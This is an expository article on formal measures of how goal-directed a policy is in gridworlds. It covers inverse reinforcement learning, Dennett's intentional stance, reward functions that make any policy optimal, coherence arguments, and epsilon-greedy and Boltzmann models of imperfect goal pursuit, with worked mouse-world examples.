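# Measuring how goal-directed a policy is in gridworlds and other small environments

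## Policies, goals and gridworlds: what is being measured

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour aims at an outcome. A mouse that turns toward a piece of cheese wherever the cheese lies seems quite goal-directed, and a falling stone does not seem goal-directed at all. Philosophers treat the capacity to pursue goals as a central part of agency. Over the past decade, partly because of concerns about safety, computer scientists have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness that give either a number or a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) trace many of the risks of advanced AI to goal-directed behaviour, and they hope that a measure will help researchers and companies keep track of it.

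Researchers have tested these measures mostly in gridworlds, small artificial environments that look like board games. The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

### Policies, rewards and values

A policy gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The definition does not involve goals, so a coin, a thermostat and a chess grandmaster all have policies.

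The standard model of a policy's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome and formally represents a goal. Many authors also call it a utility function.

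The value of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the total reward it collects on average from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\, r(s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\bigr]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $P$ is the transition rule, $r$ is the reward function, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state.

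In a gridworld the states are squares on a grid. The specification in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) is typical. A state is a pair of coordinates, the four actions move the system one square up, down, left or right, and the reward is 1 for a move that lands on the goal square and 0 for every other move. A move into a wall can leave the system where it was. If the episode ends at the goal and $\gamma$ is 0.9, a square next to the goal has an optimal value of 1, a square two moves away has 0.9, and a square three moves away has 0.81. Each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9, so the optimal policies are the ones that follow a shortest path. Several moves are often equally good, in which case the optimal policy in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) chooses among them with equal probability.

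### Which goal, and how far

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines IRL as the problem of inferring a system's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The problem is underspecified, and every policy is optimal for some reward function.

IRL also assumes that there is a goal to find. Given a record of random wandering, an IRL program will still return a reward function, the best fit among those it can express. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish inferring which goal a system is optimising, as IRL does, from measuring the extent to which the system can be described as optimising a goal at all. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work that inferred people's intentions from their movements. That work left open whether the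 thing observed was an agent.

Measuring how goal-directed a policy is requires something to compare the goal with. Most of the measures compare predictions, an idea that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

### The intentional stance and the physical stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics to trace the energy that enters the machine through its circuits. This would work in principle but take an absurd amount of labour. From the design stance, someone who knows the program follows its instructions and assumes that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, a person works out which move would be most rational, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the computer has, and expects that move. An opponent at the board usually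 does best with the intentional stance.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in *True Believers*. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downward as circumstances require.

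The intentional stance is so permissive that it seems to turn everything into an agent, so ascribing goals to something has to help an observer predict what they could not predict before. Dennett's own example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and the resulting prediction, that it will stay put, is always correct. But everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were chosen afterwards to match.

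Readers of Dennett differ on whether his account places goal-directedness in the system or in the observer. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes the intentional stance to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett gave this reading some support in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. In *True Believers* he discourages it, saying that observers can choose whether to adopt the stance but that how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other finger movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

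The dispute matters less for measurement than it may seem. Once a researcher has fixed the candidate goals, the rival description and the behaviour that counts as evidence, everyone who does the calculation gets the same answer. That answer still depends on the observer, because the researcher chooses those terms.

Orseau and colleagues set aside the design stance and turn the physical and intentional stances into two classes of description. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent description specifies the function that the system optimises. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is much easier to describe as an agent, even though it only reacts to the board. Describing its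 mechanism means listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

### The mouse world

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate their measure with a gridworld of three squares. A mouse starts in the middle square. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse sees it and moves one square left or right. Three variables describe everything: the position of the cheese ($S$), the mouse's move ($D$) and whether the mouse gets the cheese ($T$). The natural reward function gives +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. Dennett used a similar example in 1971, in which a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. He remarked that anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing anything about its training.

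A policy in the mouse world comes down to two probabilities, one for each position of the cheese. Five policies make useful test cases.

| Policy | Chance of moving right when the cheese is on the left | Chance of moving right when the cheese is on the right | Chance of getting the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% seeker | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right-goer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random mover | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
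| Avoider | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The right-goer and the random mover get the cheese equally often, so success alone does not distinguish them, even though the right-goer is perfectly predictable and the random mover can't be predicted better than chance. Predictability does not distinguish the right-goer from the seeker, and an observer who watched only trials with the cheese on the right would see no difference between them.

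The 80% seeker's errors might come from weak pursuit of the goal or from poor eyesight. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates these by comparing a system's performance with what it could achieve if it made full use of its capabilities. By that standard, a mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time may be fully goal-directed if it is short-sighted, but not if it sees well enough to do better. The measures that use only behaviour don't include this information about capabilities.

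### Likelihood, entropy, Bayes' rule and intervention

The likelihood of a behaviour under a hypothesis is the probability the hypothesis assigns to it. Probabilities of successive moves multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum is the log-likelihood. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and becomes more negative as the prediction gets worse. Suppose a forecaster always gives probability 0.8 to a step toward the cheese, and the mouse is the 80% seeker. The average log-likelihood per move is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for a forecaster who gives each direction an even chance. If a forecaster is certain that every step will be toward the cheese, the log-likelihood falls to minus infinity the first time the mouse steps away, so models of goal pursuit have to allow for errors.

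Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over the possible outcomes. Once the position of the cheese is known, the random mover's step has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two options, while the seeker's and the right-goer's steps each have an entropy of 0.

Bayes' rule converts likelihoods into probabilities for the hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. Suppose an observer thinks the mouse is equally likely to be the seeker or the random mover, then sees it step toward the cheese. That step has a likelihood of 1 for the seeker and 1/2 for the random mover, so the probability of the seeker rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After five such steps in a row, it is 32/33.

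Intervention belongs to causal models, which record what produces what as well as what goes with what. A causal Bayesian network draws the variables as points with arrows from causes to effects and gives each variable a probability conditional on its direct causes. For the mouse world the joint probability is

$$P(S, D, T) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D)$$

An intervention forces a variable to a value, which deletes that variable's factor from the formula and leaves the other factors unchanged. An observer who sees the seeker go left can be sure that the cheese is on the left, but if an experimenter pushes the mouse left, the probability that the cheese is on the left is still 1/2.

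A mechanism intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, and the system under test can learn about the change before it acts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of the mouse world in which the cheese is on the right nine times in ten and the mouse can learn the odds from repeated trials. If the experimenter changes the odds to one in ten, a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will change its rule and start going left.

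### The verdicts a measure should reproduce

Some cases seem clear without a formula. A falling stone is not goal-directed. As Orseau and colleagues point out, Newtonian physics predicts its path directly, while a goal of reaching the ground would not explain why the path is parabolic. A random walker is not goal-directed either, because no goal predicts its steps better than chance does. A mouse that reaches the cheese wherever an experimenter puts it is goal-directed.

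Kenton and colleagues describe a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, making it "accidentally optimal" for reducing the flow of water. They argue that the rock does not have this goal because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* makes a related point about a bottle cap, which is very good at keeping water in a bottle but is not an optimiser.

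The rock is a problem for any measure that looks only at what a system actually does, because in the one pipe where it sits, it does what an optimiser would do. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to the approach of Orseau and colleagues. Filan goes further and holds that agency is a mechanical fact about a system's workings, so behaviour is at best evidence of it. In the mouse world, the right-goer poses the same problem as the rock whenever the cheese is on the right.

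Intuition doesn't clearly settle whether the avoider, the mouse that stays away from the cheese, is goal-directed. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* scores random performance as 0 and full goal-directedness as 1, so worse-than-random performance gets a negative score, as a kind of anti-goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues let a policy that does as badly as possible score as high as one that does as well as possible, because neither result is likely to be an accident, though they note that a minus sign would be easy to add. Both conventions are defensible, since the avoider is very bad at reaching cheese but very good at avoiding it.

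### Why the worlds are small

Every step so far assumes quantities that are unavailable for most real systems. Calling a move optimal requires knowing the optimal policy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses grids that the system can see in full partly for this reason. The system doesn't need to form beliefs about hidden parts of the world, so standard algorithms can find the optimal policies. Computing a likelihood requires the probability of every move under every candidate goal. The gridworld of Orseau and colleagues has four candidate goals, which are coloured balloons in fixed positions, and the program solves the MDP once for each. Interventions are easy too, since the experimenter can move the cheese or rewrite the transition rule and run the trial again. The mouse world has only four deterministic policies, so a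 reader can check every figure by hand.

It is unclear whether methods and results from small environments carry over to larger ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation may be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

A small environment can also make measurements of goal-directedness misleading. Kenton and colleagues point out that when a system makes a single two-way choice, every policy already has a very short description, so a measure that depends on finding a shorter one in terms of goals cannot work. The mouse world is an example. Repeated trials, with the cheese sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, will distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that always goes right or moves at random, but not from one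 that turns toward the cheese by reflex, because the reflex and the goal predict the same moves.

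## Rewards that make any policy optimal

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so this property cannot distinguish goal-directed policies from others.

The simplest reward that makes every policy optimal is a constant one. If every square gives the same reward, every policy collects the same total. In lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning, Martin calls this a degenerate solution because a constant reward explains any policy.

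A less obvious way to make a policy optimal is to reward exactly the actions it takes. Let $r(s,a) = 1$ if the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and 0 otherwise. The policy then receives 1 at every step, and any policy that departs from it receives less. For the right-goer, this reward is 1 for each step to the right, which makes the right-goer the only optimal policy.

This second construction needs a deterministic policy. A policy that chooses at random between two moves is optimal only if both moves are equally good, so the random mover and the 80% seeker are optimal only for rewards that make left and right equally good. A definition that required exact optimality for some other kind of reward would therefore exclude both policies.

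The random mover is not goal-directed, yet it is optimal for a constant reward, so being optimal for some reward isn't enough to make a policy goal-directed. A measure has to restrict the rewards it considers, require more than optimality, or both.

### All the rewards behind one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition from the definition of optimality. A policy is optimal if, in every state, no other action has a higher value than the one it takes. The value of an action is the reward of the current state plus the discounted average value of the next state. The current state's reward is the same for every action, so it cancels, which leaves

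$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^{\pi}(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

(Here the system collects the reward of the state it is standing in. Paying on arrival instead, as in the previous section, doesn't change which policies are optimal.) Now write the rewards as a list $r$ with one entry per state, $P_\pi$ for the table of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ for the table under action $a$. The policy's values satisfy $V^\pi = r + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, and solving for $V^\pi$ gives the condition in terms of the rewards alone:

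$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\, r \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } a,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the inequality holds for each state separately. A reward of 0 everywhere always satisfies it.

For an example, turn the three squares of the mouse world into a corridor in which the mouse keeps walking, one step left or right each turn. A step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Suppose that the mouse always steps right and that $\gamma = 0.9$, and call the rewards of the left, middle and right squares $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. Once the mouse reaches the right square it stays there, so $V_3 = 10r_3$. Working backwards, $V_2 = r_2 + 9r_3$ and $V_1 = r_1 + 0.9r_2 + 8.1r_3$. Stepping right is optimal everywhere if $V_2 \ge V_1$, $V_3 \ge V_1$ and $V_3 \ge V_2$, which comes down to

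$$r_3 \ge r_2 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\,r_2 + 0.9\,r_3 \ge r_1.$$

The rewards $(0, 0, 1)$ satisfy the condition, so the mouse may be going to cheese on the right. The rewards $(-1, 0, 0)$ also satisfy it, so the mouse may be getting away from a cat on the left. It may even like the left square quite a lot, since $(0.8, 0, 1)$ satisfies the condition too. The rewards $(0.95, 0, 1)$ don't, because a mouse that started on the left would do better to stay there.

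Many rewards make the observed policy optimal, and Ng and Russell chose the one under which it beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards in the corridor must lie between −1 and 1, and the margin is the policy's advantage over the other move, summed over the squares, this rule gives $(-1, -1, 1)$. This answer is sensible if the mouse has a goal.

### Goals and biases

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal, but people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$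 if $p(R) = \pi$.

Every reward $R$ is compatible with $\pi$, because some planner ignores $R$ and returns $\pi$. For example, the right-goer might want cheese and have a planner that always turns right. Watching for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment. The ambiguity is milder when the planner is known. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that for one standard kind of noisy planner, behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

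The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They then build three odd pairs from an arbitrary policy:

- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward that pays for exactly the actions in $\pi$
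- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward produces $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each of the odd pairs is only slightly more complex than $\pi$, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also adds almost no complexity. "The seeker wants cheese and is good at getting it" is therefore about as simple as "the seeker hates cheese and is terrible at avoiding it".

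These results assume a programming language in which the operations that build the odd pairs are short. They would fail in a language designed to give the sensible pair a one-character name. Defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would endorse is much more complex than the odd ones. Their reasons concern humans. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full description of a person's planner would have to say how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and sometimes one person's judgement changes from one occasion to the next.

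This part of the argument is weak in a gridworld, where "plan perfectly" and "reward on the goal square" both have short descriptions. The sensible pair is probably about as simple as the odd ones in that setting, but simplicity still can't single it out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, because no amount of observation can establish them.

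### Does coherence imply goals?

The same problem came up in a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, anyone who breaks certain rules of consistent choice will follow a strategy that is certain to do worse than some other available strategy. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a decision-maker whose choices obey the rules acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. This seems to imply that a very intelligent system, which would not make such mistakes, would pursue goals.

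The forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) argues that a system can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. For any system, let $U(h, a)$ be 1 if its policy would take action $a$ after history $h$, and 0 otherwise. The system maximises $U$ perfectly. Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. None of them seems to have goals, but nobody could exploit them, and each maximises a utility function of this kind.

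The theorem rules out so little here because the utility function is defined over whole histories. In a deterministic world, the rules require only that preferences be transitive, and an observer can always rank the history that happened above all the others. Shah agrees that nobody would build an intelligent agent that acts like this, but that is a fact about what people build and doesn't follow from the theorem.

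*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the coherence arguments still create a pressure toward goals. This is compatible with Shah's claim, since a pressure can act on many systems without ruling out any particular behaviour. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. That is the important point for measurement, because a general tendency among systems doesn't settle whether a particular policy has a goal.

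### Restricting the rewards

The simplest guard against trivial goals is a short list of candidates. If the only candidates are the four balloons of Orseau and colleagues, the list excludes both the constant reward and the reward that copies the policy's actions. Nobody can then explain a system that runs in circles by giving it the goal of running in circles. But a list also leaves out goals that nobody thought of. If it contains only cheese, a mouse heading for a warm corner will look aimless, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that their own score can be misleadingly low for this kind of reason. A list also doesn't catch accidents like the rock in the pipe.

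Another guard is to allow rewards on states but not on actions. MacDermott and colleagues need a similar restriction for their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which scores a policy by how much better a model of goal pursuit predicts it than random guessing does. They acknowledge that if the class of utility functions is expressive enough, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful. In the mouse world, the highest possible score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The right-goer scores 0.69 toward its own moves but 0 toward the cheese, which it gets half the time, as a random mover would.

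The corridor shows more exactly what this guard does. A mouse there has eight deterministic policies, and each is optimal only if three inequalities between the values of squares hold. Suppose the mouse stays put in the left square, goes right from the middle and goes left from the right square. This is optimal only if the left square is worth at least as much as the middle, the middle at least as much as the right, and the right at least as much as the left. All three values must then be equal, which happens only if the reward is constant.

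| Move in the left, middle and right square | Behaviour | Optimal for a non-constant reward on squares? | Optimal for a reward of 1 on a single square? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left | Goes to the left end and stays | Yes | Yes, the left |
| Right, right, right | Goes to the right end and stays | Yes | Yes, the right |
| Right, left, left | Paces between left and middle | Yes | Yes, the middle |
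| Right, right, left | Paces between middle and right | Yes | Yes, the middle |
| Left, left, right | Stays at either end, goes left from the middle | Yes | No |
| Left, right, right | Stays at either end, goes right from the middle | Yes | No |
| Right, left, right | Paces between left and middle, but stays at the right end if it starts there | No | No |
| Left, right, left | Paces between middle and right, but stays at the left end if it starts there | No | No |

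Banning both rewards on actions and the constant reward rules out only two of the eight policies. The ban also fails wherever the state records the action. In the original mouse world, the square where the mouse ends up shows which way it went, so a reward for ending up on the right makes the policy of going right optimal again.

A sparse reward is 0 almost everywhere, and the last column of the table uses the sparsest kind. This removes two more policies, those of the mice that stay at whichever end they reach. That may be too strict, because a mouse that behaves this way could have the goal of avoiding a cat in the middle square. The mouse that always steps right still passes, whether it wants to be in the right square or steps right by reflex.

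A penalty on description length is more flexible because it allows any reward but gives long ones less weight. A reward that copies a complicated policy is as long as the policy, while "reach the right-hand square" is short. Shah similarly suggests that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. But the constant reward is the shortest of all, and the penalty barely penalizes rewards for simple habits. "1 for stepping right" is no longer than "1 for reaching the right-hand square", and the twitching robot's reward is also short.

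### Comparing goals with a rival explanation

Even if the allowed rewards are restricted, a measure can't distinguish a goal from a simple reflex unless it compares the goal with an explanation that doesn't involve goals. The goal's score should be how much better it predicts the policy's moves than that explanation does. A constant reward then scores zero, because it doesn't predict any particular move.

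How much this guard excludes depends on how well the rival explains behavior. MEG compares goals with random choice, and a permitted goal will predict any regular habit it fits better than random choice does. Orseau and colleagues instead use a set of rules for reacting to the cell ahead and the last move, which can describe many habits without any goal. But a rival can be too good. If it includes the reflex of turning toward the cheese, the seeker no longer provides much evidence of a goal.

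In theory, the rival set of devices, or fixed input-output rules, could include every rule that a computer can follow. The Solomonoff prior does this by giving each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more. Orseau and colleagues point out that these programs include an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal, works out the best actions and outputs them. Any agent can therefore be described as a device. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits and the goal takes $\ell(u)$ bits, this description needs at most about $\ell(u) + c$ bits.

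This limits how strongly behaviour can support the agent hypothesis. The device hypothesis always gives the observed behaviour at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the agent hypothesis gives it. If the prior odds are even, the probability that the system is an agent can't rise above $1/(1 + 2^{-c})$, however long the observer watches. If $c$ were 3, the limit would be 8/9. A real interpreter would be much longer and the limit much closer to 1, but the interpreter's length, and therefore the limit, depends on the programming language, which has nothing to do with the system's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also rests on the fact that running a planner on its reward turns any goal-based description into a plain policy.

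The speed prior penalizes programs for running time as well as length. This weakens the interpreter argument, since planning takes many steps and a device that plans is penalized for them. But the agent description avoids this penalty because it is given the optimal values without having to compute them. If every device can also be described as an agent, for instance with a reward for exactly its actions, then everything may look like an agent.

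Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping the agents, for example by giving a goal of $\ell(u)$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. A goal that copies a 20-bit rule then has a weight of $2^{-40}$, so the plain rule gets more weight unless the penalty for its running time exceeds 20 bits. They don't derive the factor of 2, and with a larger one, fewer systems would be classified as agents. Their experiments use neither prior and instead compare the four balloon goals with the table of simple reactions. A system is classified as an agent there if one of those goals, or a mixture of them, predicted its moves better than the table did.

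## Models of imperfect pursuit: epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann choice

A goal ranks a system's possible moves but doesn't determine how likely each one is. To get probabilities from the ranking, a likelihood-based measure needs an assumption about how often a goal-seeker takes a move that isn't the best, and which of the other moves it takes instead. In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, one system took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away. A model of a perfect balloon-seeker would rule this system out at its first wrong step. Orseau and colleagues' model allows for errors and gives the path a log-likelihood of −72.0, compared with −83.5 for the table of simple reactions and about −91.5 for a random choice among four directions. Their method therefore gives a probability of almost 1 that the system is an agent, despite its detours.

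### Epsilon-greedy choice

An epsilon-greedy policy takes an optimal action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and errs otherwise. If $A$ is the set of actions and $A^*(s)$ is the set of optimal ones in situation $s$, Orseau and colleagues use

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{|A^*(s)|} & \text{if } a \text{ is optimal} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\varepsilon}{|A| - |A^*(s)|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

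The usual version in reinforcement learning spreads $\varepsilon$ over all the actions, including the optimal ones. Orseau and colleagues changed it so that they could average the likelihood exactly over every $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, which means that the observer doesn't need to know how error-prone the system is. For $T$ two-way choices, $T^+$ of them optimal, the average is

$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}.$$

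If a mouse steps toward the cheese in 8 of 10 trials, averaging uniformly over $\varepsilon$ gives its sequence of steps a probability of $1/(11 \times 45) \approx 0.0020$, about twice the 0.0010 from random guessing. The best single value, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, would give 0.0067, but the observer would have had to pick it in advance.

The average includes values of $\varepsilon$ close to 1, which describe a mouse that nearly always errs. In the mouse world, ten steps toward the cheese out of ten therefore get a likelihood of 1/11, and so do ten steps away from it, because a mouse that avoids the cheese fits the model as a cheese-seeker that always makes the wrong choice.

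### Boltzmann choice

A Boltzmann policy makes an action more likely the more valuable it is:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. Only differences in value matter, since the odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))}$. The policy is uniformly random at $\beta = 0$, approaches an optimal policy as $\beta$ grows, and favours worse actions when $\beta$ is negative.

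One argument for this formula is the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Under this principle, an observer chooses the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what they know, because any other would add an assumption without evidence. Ziebart (2010) extended the principle to sequences of decisions, and MacDermott and colleagues apply it with a single constraint, the policy's average utility.

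The derivation is short for a single choice. Let action $a$ have utility $U_a$ and probability $p_a$, and suppose the observer knows only that the average utility is $u$. The task is to maximise $-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a$ subject to $\sum_a p_a = 1$ and $\sum_a p_a U_a = u$. Give the constraints the Lagrange multipliers $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and set the derivative with respect to $p_a$ to zero:

$$-\ln p_a - 1 + \lambda + \beta U_a = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_a = e^{\lambda - 1}\, e^{\beta U_a}.$$

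Since the factor $e^{\lambda-1}$ is the same for every action and the probabilities must sum to 1, we get the Boltzmann formula. The parameter $\beta$ is the multiplier on the utility constraint, and its value depends on $u$. If the constraint is on average utility across several situations, the same $\beta$ applies in each.

Now take the 80% seeker, with a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. Its average utility is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The Boltzmann probability of stepping toward the cheese is

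$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta}},$$

which equals 0.8 when $e^{2\beta} = 4$, so $\beta = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This policy's average log-likelihood is 0.19 per move better than chance.

The Boltzmann formula depends on the scale of the rewards. If an observer fixes $\beta$ at 1 instead of fitting it, the model predicts the seeker with a log-likelihood of −0.13 per move when cheese is worth ±1 and −0.018 when it is worth ±2, so the seeker looks more goal-directed only because the observer chose larger numbers. For the 80% seeker, the same change lowers the log-likelihood from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than random guessing. MEG avoids the problem by fitting $\beta$ separately for each goal, since doubling the utilities just halves the fitted $\beta$. Epsilon-greedy choice avoids it too, because it uses only the ranking of the actions.

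### A slip next to a cliff

In the mouse world, an epsilon-greedy mouse with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a Boltzmann mouse with $\beta = \ln 2$ have the same policy, because the mouse can err in only one way and every error is equally bad. The two models give different policies when some errors are worse than others.

Suppose the mouse is on a ledge with four possible moves. Going forward has a value of 10, bumping into the wall 9, stepping back 8 and stepping off the cliff −10. With $\beta = 1$, setting $\varepsilon = 0.335$ gives the best move the same probability in both models.

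| Move | Value | Epsilon-greedy probability | Boltzmann probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Into the wall | 9 | 0.112 | 0.245 |
| Back | 8 | 0.112 | 0.090 |
| Off the cliff | −10 | 0.112 | 0.0000000014 |

A step off the cliff has a log-likelihood of −2.2 under the epsilon-greedy model and −20.4 under the Boltzmann model. Relative to random guessing, which gives −1.4 for any move, one correct step forward makes up for the fall under the epsilon-greedy model, while it takes 20 under the Boltzmann model.

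A measure that fits $\beta$ will lower it to account for the falls, which weakens its predictions everywhere else. If the mouse follows the epsilon-greedy column, the best $\beta$ is about 0.07, which makes forward, wall and back almost equally likely. The fitted model then beats random guessing by 0.09 per move, while an epsilon-greedy model of the same mouse beats it by 0.38.

MacDermott and colleagues measured MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a reward of +10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. An optimal policy scored 37.8, but an epsilon-greedy policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ scored only 2.4. The same epsilon-greedy policy scored 26.1 when a neural network searched for the reward that fitted it best. The fitted reward probably penalised the cliff less, which would make occasional falls less surprising.

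Which model is better depends on what causes the errors. A mouse on ice slips regardless of what is below it, as in the epsilon-greedy model, but a mouse that can see the drop will probably take more care near the edge, as in the Boltzmann model.

### Duplicate options

The Boltzmann formula is a case of a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. The bus company then paints half its buses blue, and the commuter doesn't care about the colour. The rule now gives driving, the red bus and the blue bus a probability of 1/3 each, but a real commuter would presumably still drive half the time.

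The same thing happens in the mouse world if there are three identical doors on the side without the cheese. With $\beta = \ln 2$, the predicted chance of going to the cheese falls from 0.8 to 0.57. If the real mouse still succeeds 80% of the time and splits its errors equally among the three wrong doors, the best-fitting $\beta$ rises from 0.69 to 1.24, although the mouse hasn't changed. Its score also rises, from 0.19 to 0.67, because a random mover now finds the cheese only a quarter of the time. If the three doors are on the side with the cheese instead, the score falls to about 0.01.

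This is partly reasonable, since success means less when it is easier. But if the doors lead to the same place, counting them as three options or one is arbitrary. MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation of MEG, whose result can depend on how finely the researcher describes a decision. The epsilon-greedy formula above gives a success probability of $1-\varepsilon$ however many wrong doors there are, but a comparison with random choice among the doors still depends on their number.

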